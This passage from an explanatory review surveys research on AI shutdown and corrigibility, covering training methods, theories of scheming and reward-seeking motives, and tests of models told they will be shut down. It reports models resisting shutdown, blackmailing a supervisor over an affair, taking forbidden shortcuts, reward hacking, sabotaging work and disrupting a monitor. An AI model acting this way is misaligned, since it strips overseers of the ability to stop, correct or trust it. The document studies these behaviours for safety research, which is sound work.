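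A later version has a stronger test. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 prompts from 40 kinds of task. Each prompt offered a better and a worse option for both a short run and a long one. They first tested the models on 500 prompts of the same form about new kinds of task. They then used another 500 prompts with a problem absent from training, in which the model could accept a lower score at each length to make an early shutdown less likely. As in the numerical example, doing so raised the average score. The researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model.

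| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

A general drift towards random answers can't explain these changes, because it would have moved both averages towards 0.5. Qwen's average went past 0.5, and Llama's moved away from it. How reassuring the result is depends on how the model picks its answers. A model that always gives its most likely answer would almost never influence shutdown, but one that samples from its probabilities, as deployed models often do, would still influence it in 23 to 30% of cases, although Thornley's rule allows none.

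Three controls, of 200 prompts each, tested whether the models had learned the intended rule or a simpler one:

| Effect of influencing shutdown | What Thornley's rule recommends | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at each length and on average | Influence it | Favoured it | Reluctant |
| No cost at either length | No preference | Nearly indifferent | Reluctant |
| Worse at each length and on average | Leave it alone | Weakly against | Against |

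Qwen's answers lean in the direction the rule requires, but a model that had fully learned the rule would firmly reject the last option. Llama seems to have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone". That habit gives up reward that the rule would let the model keep, though an operator might welcome it. The habit also suggests that Llama responds more to the topic of shutdown than to the costs in the prompt. If so, it might not appear when an agent can prolong its run in a way that nobody has labelled as avoiding shutdown.

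The later version compares each trained model only with the same model before fine-tuning. It doesn't include a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same prompts with an ordinary reward, so we can't tell how much of the change came from DReST and how much from training on this kind of question. The April experiment included such a copy, but used a smaller model and the weaker test.

### Rewarding corrigible answers directly

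DReST and Hudson's transformation both change the incentives an agent faces. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI took a less theoretical approach in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarding a language model for good conduct in realistic conversations. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, planning for what might go wrong, and corrigibility. They count a model as corrigible if it stays open to direction, asks what people intend, accepts correction or shutdown, preserves oversight and avoids manipulation. This definition is broader than Thornley's requirement and closer to that of Soares and colleagues.

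Jagadeesh and colleagues tested seven traits, including corrigibility. For each trait, a language model wrote conversations in 12 areas such as medicine, law and engineering, each with its own marking criteria. The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture with this material and compared the resulting model with one trained for equally long on the ordinary mixture alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the corrigibility score rose from 0.264 to 0.468, which moved it from the lowest of the seven traits to the second lowest.

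The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations, which covered deception, cheating at programming tasks, health advice and other topics. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant. On the 16 evaluations drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, where a model has fewer clues that someone is testing it, the average gain was 3.6 points. In another run, where all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health.

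A control model was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. Since the conversations were the same, the difference must come from the reward. None of the ten evaluations measured corrigibility, so the control supports the method in general but provides less evidence about whether models accept correction.

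More frequent refusals account for some of the gains. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversation. When the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused, the corrigibility score still rose from 0.281 to 0.483, but the gain on a test for scheming almost disappeared, with scores of 0.549 and 0.551.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also report that the trained model is harder to corrupt. They fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, and its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08. The score of a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning fell by 0.36 after the same fine-tuning. Because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, the researchers acknowledge that any long run of it might have had this effect.

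The finding also raises a problem for corrigibility. Developers correct a model's faults by training it further, and if harmful training changes the weights less, a legitimate correction may too, even if the model does nothing to resist it. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn against locking in traits that later prove undesirable. They found that the trained model responded to helpful prompts as readily as before, but did not report whether it was still as easy to retrain for a good purpose.

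### Lost performance, new agents and harder tests

Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make systems worse at their work. This objection applies to the three methods to different degrees. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured no loss. Their model scored 0.762 on a test of graduate-level science and 0.305 on software engineering, while the ordinary model scored 0.715 and 0.234. Hudson proved that there is no loss before an update arrives, provided the predictions are accurate.

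DReST is more vulnerable to Thorstad's argument. In the example with the two coins, a perfectly trained DReST agent averages 3 points a run, while an ordinary agent averages 4. The DReST agent still has a Usefulness of 1, because that measure ignores the reward the agent gives up by choosing the short run. If the coins were worth 1 and 100, the DReST agent would average 50.5 points, compared with 100 for the ordinary agent. A high Usefulness score therefore doesn't rebut Thorstad's argument.

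Thornley replies that useful agents will rarely choose their own run length directly. When shutdown is a matter of chance, the agent would act like someone who is certain they can't affect how long they live, and such a person can still work well. Some loss of usefulness still seems unavoidable. If running out of power counts as shutdown, a robot that won't give up anything for a longer run has no reason to spend a minute plugging itself in. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested how well such agents perform on scores that aren't adjusted for run length.

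Whether these training objectives are worth their drawbacks depends on how much models would resist shutdown without them. A developer who shares Thorstad's doubts about catastrophic resistance may still want a way to prevent ordinary resistance that has few drawbacks.

A further difficulty is that an agent that accepts its own shutdown could first start a second agent that doesn't. The DReST reward does not prevent this if the second agent improves the result at each run length. Supporters of the proposal reply that an exact copy would inherit the same neutrality, that building a different agent would take a training run, which people could notice, and that an agent of this kind would not give anything up to hide what it was doing. But an agent with internet access could also use an existing model that never had this training, without copying itself or training anything.

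Hudson extends the transformation to cover this case. The agent can refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates, so it loses nothing by making them correctable. If it creates agents that are not correctable, it receives a penalty larger than any possible gain on the task. This works only if the designers can recognise the forbidden actions, and Hudson suggests starting with those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That definition would not cover calling an existing model either.

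All of these tests are much simpler than the situation of an agent that could really resist shutdown. The grids in the DReST experiments have at most a few dozen cells, and the language models chose among options that stated each one's effect on shutdown and what the agent would give up for it. An agent working on a company's computers would have to discover both for itself over many steps, without a list of options. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that use web browsers and command lines.

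They also leave open whether neutrality is easier to instil than good values. Thornley expects so, because a training program can measure a run's length and reward it without error, but can only estimate whether an answer was good. If that is wrong, the method would tend to fail in systems whose goals had also gone wrong, which are the ones it is meant to make safe.

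## Behaviour and motives that the reward does not settle

A reward can depend only on what a model does and the consequences. Two models that act alike throughout training therefore earn the same reward, even if they act for different reasons. Those reasons can lead them to act differently after training.

Suppose a company trains an assistant to manage its servers. Now and then an operator orders it to stop in the middle of a task, and it earns a point for stopping promptly. Three versions of the assistant stop every time:

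- One values correction and wants its operators to be able to stop it.
- One wants reward and has learned that stopping earns a point.
- One wants to keep as many servers as possible running for years to come. It expects its developers to retrain it if it refuses an order, and it would then lose that goal.

The three versions tie, so the reward provides no gradient between them. A KL penalty doesn't separate them either if their output probabilities in training are identical. The differences appear only later:

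| Later situation | Values correction | Wants reward | Protects its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will score how it responds to the order | Stops | Unclear | Stops if its developers might find out |
| Its developers credibly offer ten points for ignoring the order | Stops | Ignores the order | Stops, to keep its goal hidden |
| It can copy itself to a computer beyond the company's control | Declines | Copies itself only if that earns reward | Copies itself |

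*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses the unclear case. An assistant that wants reward may always act as though it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. In that case, it would stop. Otherwise, its other motives may take over once it believes no reward is at stake.

The ten-point offer is a simple version of what Redwood Research calls an honest test, which truthfully offers a model control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container. A model that wants reward now should in theory accept if it believes the offer. A model that values correction would decline, but so would one with a long-term goal to protect. Passing the test therefore doesn't distinguish the best of the three assistants from the most dangerous.

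### Which motives survive training

Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* in 2025 to predict which motives training leaves in place. It treats a motive as a *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside the network that influences what the model does, and follows the consequences of its actions through a causal graph. For the server assistant, a simplified graph is:

stopping when told → high reward → training strengthens the pattern behind the action → the pattern influences behaviour in deployment → long-term consequences, such as control over servers

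A pattern is *fit* if its actions in training lead to its having influence in deployment. Redwood Research sorts the fittest motives into three families, according to the part of the graph they aim at:

1. *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment, or something that comes just before it, such as reward.
2. *Schemers* want something that comes after influence in deployment, so they seek that influence as a means.
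3. *Kludges* are collections of motives aimed at earlier points, such as stopping when told, which together produce the fittest behaviour in training.

The assistant that wants reward is a fitness-seeker, and the one that protects its servers is a schemer. The one that values correction is a kludge, and it is as fit as the others only if training never rewards behaviour that conflicts with that value. If the assistant sometimes earns more reward by hiding a mistake from its operators, the version that values correction is less fit than the others.

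When all three families fit equally well, the graph can't be used to predict which one will arise. Redwood Research attributes the outcome to "implicit priors", meaning whatever else makes training more likely to produce one pattern than another. A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a kludge, because training strengthens it in more situations. But a schemer also needs a computation that checks whether seeking influence still serves its long-term goal. If the result never changes the model's behaviour in training, that computation may disappear, leaving a model that seeks influence for its own sake. These mechanisms are plausible but have not been measured, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

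Developers' tests can also affect which motives remain. If developers discard every model that accepts the ten-point offer, they remove the assistant that wants reward but keep the schemer and any model that gives up reward because it wants above all to be deployed. Redwood Research warns that repeatedly selecting against visible misalignment may produce models like these, which are much harder to detect.

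Proponents of the behavioural selection model accept that it leaves out what an AI might conclude by thinking about its own motives. Redwood Research expects a wish for reward to be unstable under such reflection. A model that wants reward has little reason to preserve that wish for the future, so even a weak long-term goal may prevail over it. "Reward" also has no clear meaning in many situations that a powerful system might consider, such as having full control of the process that assigns it. An assistant could therefore finish training wanting reward and later come to act like the schemer without further training.

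### What a reward strengthens

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that even if training maximises reward, the trained model does not necessarily want reward. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". The robot may later learn what the button does, but thoughts about the button did not lead to the earlier presses, so those presses did not strengthen them. A robot that cares about tidying has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing at the expense of tidying.

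Turner's essay claims that trained agents will not primarily value their reward, and that reward is better understood as something that shapes an agent's computations than as a measure of how good outcomes are. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, and accepts that reward could become an agent's goal if the agent was already thinking about reward when it took the rewarded actions.

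Turner also agrees that training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object in every training maze, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. This argument is compatible with the earlier calculations of which actions training makes more likely, because those calculations do not depend on what the model wants.

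This argument has less force for systems that plan. In a discussion of Turner's later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a reader points out that tree search, a planning method used in programs like AlphaGo, maximises reward directly. Turner replies by granting that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, does maximise reward.

For language models trained with policy gradients, the motives that training reinforces depend largely on the reasoning that precedes a rewarded action. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that models learned in pretraining. A reward for stopping should therefore also strengthen whatever the server assistant already tends to think before it stops, whether that is "the operator may know something I don't" or "someone is probably grading this". On this view, the starting model determines which of the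 motives compatible with the reward is reinforced. This goes further than Turner's essay, since Turner had not yet analysed how pretraining affects the argument.

### Counting the goals that fit training

Another way to predict what happens in a tie is to count the goals that would produce the same behaviour in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) do this for shutdown in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every assignment of rewards to states that makes the agent's actions in training optimal. They assume that the agent learns a goal drawn at random from this set. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or do something else.

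Suppose that nine other states are within reach, and that the agent can keep returning to any of them. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take a compatible goal that favours shutdown. The agent can visit the shutdown state only once but can collect the reward of another state repeatedly. If the discount factor is high enough, shutdown can be the best choice only if its reward is higher than that of any of the nine.
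2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the nine states. That state now has the higher reward and can pay it repeatedly, so the new goal favours staying on.
3. Training never visited these states, so the new goal should fit training as well as the old one did.
4. The nine possible swaps produce nine different goals. For every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least nine favour staying on.

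At most one goal in ten therefore favours shutdown. With n such states, the share that avoids it is at least n/(n + 1).

The discount factor determines how much repeated visits are worth. At 0.9, a state that the agent can enter on its next move and stay in forever counts as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 visits. If shutdown gives 6 points once and this state gives 0.5 per visit, shutdown has the higher return, 6 against 5. After the two rewards are swapped, staying on has the higher return, 60 against 0.5.

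#### Testing the swap

For the third step, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training, but the step also requires that the agent couldn't have reached the unseen states from its training states.

Suppose a robot in training always turns left at a junction and reaches a depot worth 10 points, where the run ends. A right turn would have led to a hallway where it could shut down or enter any of nine rooms and stay there. This behaviour fits a goal that still gives 10 points for the depot but gives 6 for shutdown and nothing for the hallway or the rooms. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning right is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points under that goal, less than the 10 points for turning left.

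If we swap the 6 points from shutdown to one of the rooms, turning right becomes worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 points. The robot should then have turned right, so the new goal does not fit training. The same is true for every other room. Only one of these ten goals fits training, and it favours shutdown.

This example satisfies every assumption the paper lists about the environment and the rewards but reverses the result for these ten goals. The original pattern returns with smaller rewards. If the reward to be placed is 0.5 points, turning right is worth at most 4.5, so all ten goals fit training and nine of them favour staying on. The overall share that favours staying on depends on how large the rewards tend to be.

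The theorem holds under the extra assumption that no action available in training leads to the unseen states involved in the swaps. This assumption is met if someone carries the robot to a building it couldn't have reached by itself, or if a game designer moves the coin in CoinRun. It fails for an agent that could have left its training environment and never did. Even then, a real robot may have turned left only because it didn't know what was on the right. The definition of a compatible goal doesn't account for this ignorance, so the robot could still have learned one of the nine goals the definition excludes.

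The random draw is a bigger weakness. Thorstad's criticism of the earlier theorem about power applies here too, because the swaps treat each room's value as independent of what is in it. Krakovna and Kramar describe the random draw as a simplification and hope later work will examine how likely it is to hold.

### Many possible schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates how likely training is to produce a schemer, a model that does well in training in substantial part to gain power later. He gives a subjective probability of about 25% for a model somewhat better than human level that has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and has gone through ordinary pretraining and RLHF on varied, long real-world tasks.

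The basic argument is again a counting argument. A model that does well in training because it values correction or wants reward needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as more servers, paperclips or happiness, since each of these could give it a reason to do well in training. There are therefore many more possible schemers than other models that earn high reward.

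Carlsmith doesn't think this alone makes schemers more likely, because training may favour another kind of model. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, and each weight update could halve the possibilities, 100 updates would be enough to cancel the schemers' advantage. A very large training run has far more than that. Carlsmith puts more weight on the argument that there seem to be many ways to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless there is a strong reason to expect training to avoid it. Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal.

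#### Simpler goals

Training may also favour simple models, either because they leave more of the network free for earning reward or because the learning process is biased towards them. This might favour schemers, because training could give them the simplest of a huge range of long-term goals.

Carlsmith estimates that the benefit of a schemer's simpler goal is tiny. Any capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward anyway, so a more complex goal needs only enough extra parameters to point to the right concept. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a million billion), 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters in a model that may have a trillion.

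Scheming also has disadvantages, because a schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether an opportunity to escape is real or a trap set by its developers. Carlsmith guesses that these disadvantages substantially outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal, and suggests that developers could increase them, for instance by giving models less time to reason.

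#### The smallest change

The path training takes may matter more than the properties of the finished model. Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins, but it has instead learned the goal of collecting any round gold object, and by now understands how its training works. Training could fix its remaining mistakes either by narrowing the goal to coins or by extending it to all round gold objects for all time. In the second case, the model would collect the coins its developers want so that they leave its goal unchanged and it can pursue that goal later.

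If training makes whichever change is smaller, the number of possible schemers matters again. Carlsmith compares the situation to a town with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the restaurant nearest a given house is probably Chinese. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood, their greater number doesn't make one likely to be the nearest. Schemer goals may be similarly clustered, because a model that cares only about the current task would have to start caring about something beyond it to have any of them.

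Training also moves in small steps and continues in a direction only if each step raises the reward. A model that becomes slightly more concerned about the future may earn no extra reward until it is concerned enough to scheme. Earlier training will have brought the model fairly close to the intended goal. And if its behaviour comes from a tangle of habits rather than a single stored goal, redirecting all of them towards the distant future would probably take more work than correcting a few. Carlsmith still finds the argument worrying, because it's unclear whether these obstacles are enough.

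### Whether counting is evidence at all

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this style of reasoning and parody it using an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers from 992 example problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so almost every function that gets the 992 examples right gives wrong answers elsewhere. By a counting argument, the network should therefore fail on new problems, but it learned to solve them.

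Networks can represent the bad functions. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were often close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which classified 98.5% of new cases correctly. Ordinary training thus reliably selected one representable policy from among a great many bad ones with almost the same training score.

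Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Counting goals makes schemers overwhelmingly likely, while counting only "schemes" and "doesn't scheme" gives a 50% chance of scheming. They also argue that a goal is usually a summary of how a system behaves, not a separate part of the network that training could fill with any content. If so, possible goals are the wrong things to count.

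The parody is a strong objection to drawing probabilities directly from counts, including the random draw in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. But Carlsmith had already declined to rely on the strict version of the argument. Belrose and Pope think the looser version fails too, because people could have used it just as well to predict that networks would not generalise.

But success on new addition problems doesn't show that training will produce the right motive. The CoinRun agents also generalised well, but two goals fitted their training and they pursued the wrong one. When several motives fit the training, the biases of the learning process can favour a good one or a bad one, so we need evidence about which they favour.

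Belrose and Pope briefly offer some evidence of this kind. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it can escape. This counts against schemers, but it doesn't help decide between an assistant that values correction and one that wants reward, since neither needs to wait for a chance to escape.

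### Rewarding one behaviour and changing others

Rewarding one kind of behaviour can change others. In an OpenAI experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good conduct, including corrigibility, and found improvements in areas that the reward did not cover. Bad behaviour can also spread from one area to others.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximise its payoff over repeated rounds against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. The model was then consistently more selfish and individualistic than before in the Dictator Game, where one player divides a sum with another who has no say, on a test of how it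 weighed its own gain against other people's, and on a questionnaire about narcissism.

The Dictator Game also involves choosing between payoffs, so a model that had only learned to take the larger amount would change its answers there too. The questionnaire is further from the training task, but a model's answers about itself may not predict its behaviour.

A larger group of studies concerns *reward hacking*, earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program skip its tests and report success. Yudelson and Ivanov summarise the earlier results in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* before adding their own. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that described the hacks, then trained them on coding tasks that the company used in production. The models learned to hack,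 and also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work.

Three measures prevented the wider misalignment: stopping the hacking, adding more varied safety training through RLHF, and instructing the model to hack during training, which is called *inoculation prompting*. With this instruction, the model can earn the same reward for the same hack, but the hack now follows instructions instead of violating them. In terms of the behavioural selection model, a model with an obedient motive can then earn as much reward as one with a deceptive motive. This suggests that how a reward generalises depends partly on how the model understands the rewarded action.

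Later attempts found less spread from reward hacking to wider misalignment. When the UK's AI Security Institute reproduced the work with openly available models, the models consistently learned to reward hack, but wider misalignment appeared only in some runs. Overall misalignment scores were about 4 to 12% in the clearest cases.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on a varied set of coding tasks with flawed scoring, without telling them about the flaws. Both learned to hack the scoring, and GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" first. After training, both models also tried more hacks in new settings, including a chess game against a strong program. But their scores stayed close to zero on the six misalignment tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training.

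The researchers then tried the reverse of inoculation prompting by telling the models during training that hacking was terrible and they must never do it. The models hacked less briefly, then went back to it without mentioning the instruction, and wider misalignment still did not appear. This complicates the lesson from Anthropic's experiment, because here the models could learn to break an explicit rule without becoming generally disobedient.

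Yudelson and Ivanov think the models acquired a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, but no general drive for reward. In unfamiliar settings, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up, even when a better one was easy to find. This fits Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever led to it and need not produce a wish for reward. The trained models sought reward more often than the original models on some tests, mainly where the task resembled their training or the scoring was easy to guess.

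Both models did develop wider misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov used supervised fine-tuning to repeat an experiment in which a model learns to write insecure code by imitation and then gives malicious advice on unrelated subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect, which does not depend on reward.

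The synthetic documents may explain why this result differs from Anthropic's. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that training on documents about reward hacking could lead a model to treat it as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character, so that strengthening the trait also strengthens the character. They did not test this separately, and the models, tasks and training settings also differed. Their own training may also have been too short or too narrow to produce a more general motive.

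## What language models do when told they will be shut down

In most shutdown tests, researchers give a finished model a task, tell it partway through that it is about to be switched off, and record what it does. This directly measures the behaviour that training selected, but it can't identify which part of training selected it, because the tests don't vary the training as the reward-hacking experiments did.

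Thorstad recounts a well-known case in which Anthropic gave Claude 4 a set of fictional emails. The emails showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran a simpler test for Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

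Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt added that models should comply even if this interfered with their current task. It resisted in 2% when told that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

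The same weights that usually produced resistance in all three models could therefore also produce compliance. Thorstad finds the high initial rates of resistance unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and nothing indicated that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also points out that the task involved no serious harm, and that after a simple instruction, resistance persisted mainly in one of the thirteen models. This last result is reassuring only when operators give that instruction.

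### Ambiguous instructions or a drive to finish

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority. Their team built a similar test and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a run as a failure unless the model immediately let the shutdown go ahead. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when the prompt did not mention shutdown in advance, and in 84% when the prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown. It complied every time when the prompt stated that shutdown took precedence over the maths and explained how to comply.

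Gemini still complied every time, even when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. Part of the improvement may have come from the explanation of how to comply, since Gemini had sometimes stopped responding, apparently because it took that to be what shutting down required.

In the most informative variation, the order to shut down arrived after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied in every run. A model whose goal was to keep running for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist then as before, whereas one whose only goal was to finish the maths would have had none. The artificial setting complicates the interpretation, because Gemini sometimes considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. It did so in a third of the runs where it failed to comply without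 advance warning, and in 89% of a smaller number of failures with the warning.

The Palisade researchers reply that they never claimed to have found a survival drive, and that they too attribute the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks. They add that some models still resisted when given Palisade's version of the "takes precedence" instruction. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own.

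How much a drive to finish tasks matters is still disputed. An agent with no lasting wish to survive could still resist shutdown in many tasks if it concludes each time that being switched off would stop it from finishing. But if one clear sentence of instruction reliably overrides that reasoning, operators have a practical means of control that they would lack with an agent pursuing a goal of its own. The maths test can't show how reliably such an instruction would work in longer tasks, or in situations its author did not foresee.

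### Shortcuts in realistic office work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents break rules when doing so helps with their task. They built seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Two involve shutdown. In one, the agent must save a training run before a cost-control system ends it, and the shortcut interferes with that system. In the other, it must submit its analyses before the machine it works on is decommissioned, and the shortcut keeps the machine running. The other five concern matters such as budgets, computing quotas and maintenance rules, so most of the results are about rule-breaking in general.

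Ten models did each task three times in each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 17% of their runs and accounted for two thirds of all cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, including the one about the decommissioned machine but not the one about the training run.

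Changing one condition at a time helped identify what led the models to take the shortcut. The rates below follow from the counts and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut (%) |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9 |
| Same, with success described as critical | 1.9 |
| Same, with vague rules | 6.7 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1 |
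| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6 |

Models rarely took a shortcut that brought them no closer to finishing, even when the rules allowed it. They took forbidden shortcuts most often when they could not finish any other way. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. In 74 of the 83 cases where the record clearly showed that the model took a shortcut to complete the task, it had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document that stated the limit.

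One would expect this pattern from a drive to finish, and ambiguity can't explain all of it, because the shortcut was still forbidden when the official procedure stopped working. But clearer instructions helped here too. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most cases, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

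### Orders the model can verify

A model may keep working after an order to stop because it cannot tell whether the order is genuine. Agents read files and web pages that outsiders can write, and developers train them to ignore commands planted there (prompt injections). In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a tool for checking whether a shutdown request carried the trusted operator's signature.

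The researchers took records of agents at work, cut each one off at some point, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to continue. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, where they carry out tasks by typing commands; and SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions with coding assistants. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

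The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmark collections with shutdown requests that had no signature, named no operator and could not be checked. In another test without signatures, they planted 32 false shutdown requests in the data that each model read during Terminal-Bench tasks, and the correct response was to continue the task.

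| Model | SWE-bench: failed to stop, with / without check (%) | Terminal-Bench: failed to stop, with / without check (%) | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 / 8.7 | 11.7 / 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 / 16.0 | 8.5 / 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 / 11.0 | 3.9 / 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 / 6.7 | 1.1 / 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
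| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 / 3.7 | 0.0 / 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored 23% of the unsigned requests on Terminal-Bench but none of the requests whose signatures it could check, and it stopped for only one false request. Much of its apparent shutdown resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when told to, but it also stopped for most of the false requests. A test that counted only how often a model stopped would rank Gemini above a Fable 5 that couldn't check signatures, even though an outsider can interrupt Gemini far more easily.

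Some models did not stop even after checking the signature and learning that the request was genuine, so suspicion does not explain every failure. Such cases made up 61% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench, or between about 0.2 and 0.9% of all tests. In one, Kimi chose to postpone a scheduled shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Some of the other failures look more like mistakes. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures whose stated reasons the researchers classified, the model agreed to stop, gave no reason for delay and then selected "defer".

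Models that gave a reason often said they were putting the task first, as they did in 12% of failures on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 26% on SWE-chat. Requests to stop because the token budget had nearly run out sometimes had the opposite effect. Kimi responded to one by planning to apply its fix quickly. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, though, and in half of the SWE-bench failures the model gave none.

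These rates are far below those in the maths test, but the two tests measure different things. Models in the maths test could act against the shutdown, whereas Biyani and colleagues blocked the model's commands and recorded only its response to a request that had already arrived. As they acknowledge, a model that talked its operator out of sending the request would score as fully compliant. Grok 4 resisted shutdown the most in the maths test and Grok 4.6 was among the most compliant models here, but the change of test could explain this difference as easily as the change of model.

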